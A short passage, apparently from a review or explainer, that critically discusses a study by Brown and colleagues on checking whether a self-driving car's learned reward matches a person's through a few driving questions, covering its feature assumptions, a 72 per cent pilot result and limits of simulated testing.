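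These numbers depend on the strong assumption that the person and the car both score driving as a weighted sum of the same features. In the original study of that road, five features described everything a driver could care about. Brown and colleagues reply that a neural network could learn complex features, that robots can ask for new ones when they cannot explain someone's answers, and that an approximate set may be good enough. Their simulated experiment can't test this reply because the program that answered the questions used exactly the same features as the car. A car could pass all six questions and still do something that no feature measures, such as frightening cyclists.

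A pilot in which the researchers answered the questions themselves did less well, with a best accuracy of 72 per cent on a set chosen to contain similar numbers of aligned and misaligned rewards. They counted a reward as aligned if the drive it produced looked reasonable, and acknowledge that this ignores situations a reasonable driver seldom reaches. In both experiments, an algorithm chose informative pairs from simulated driving, so 50 pairs from an ordinary log could teach a learner much less.
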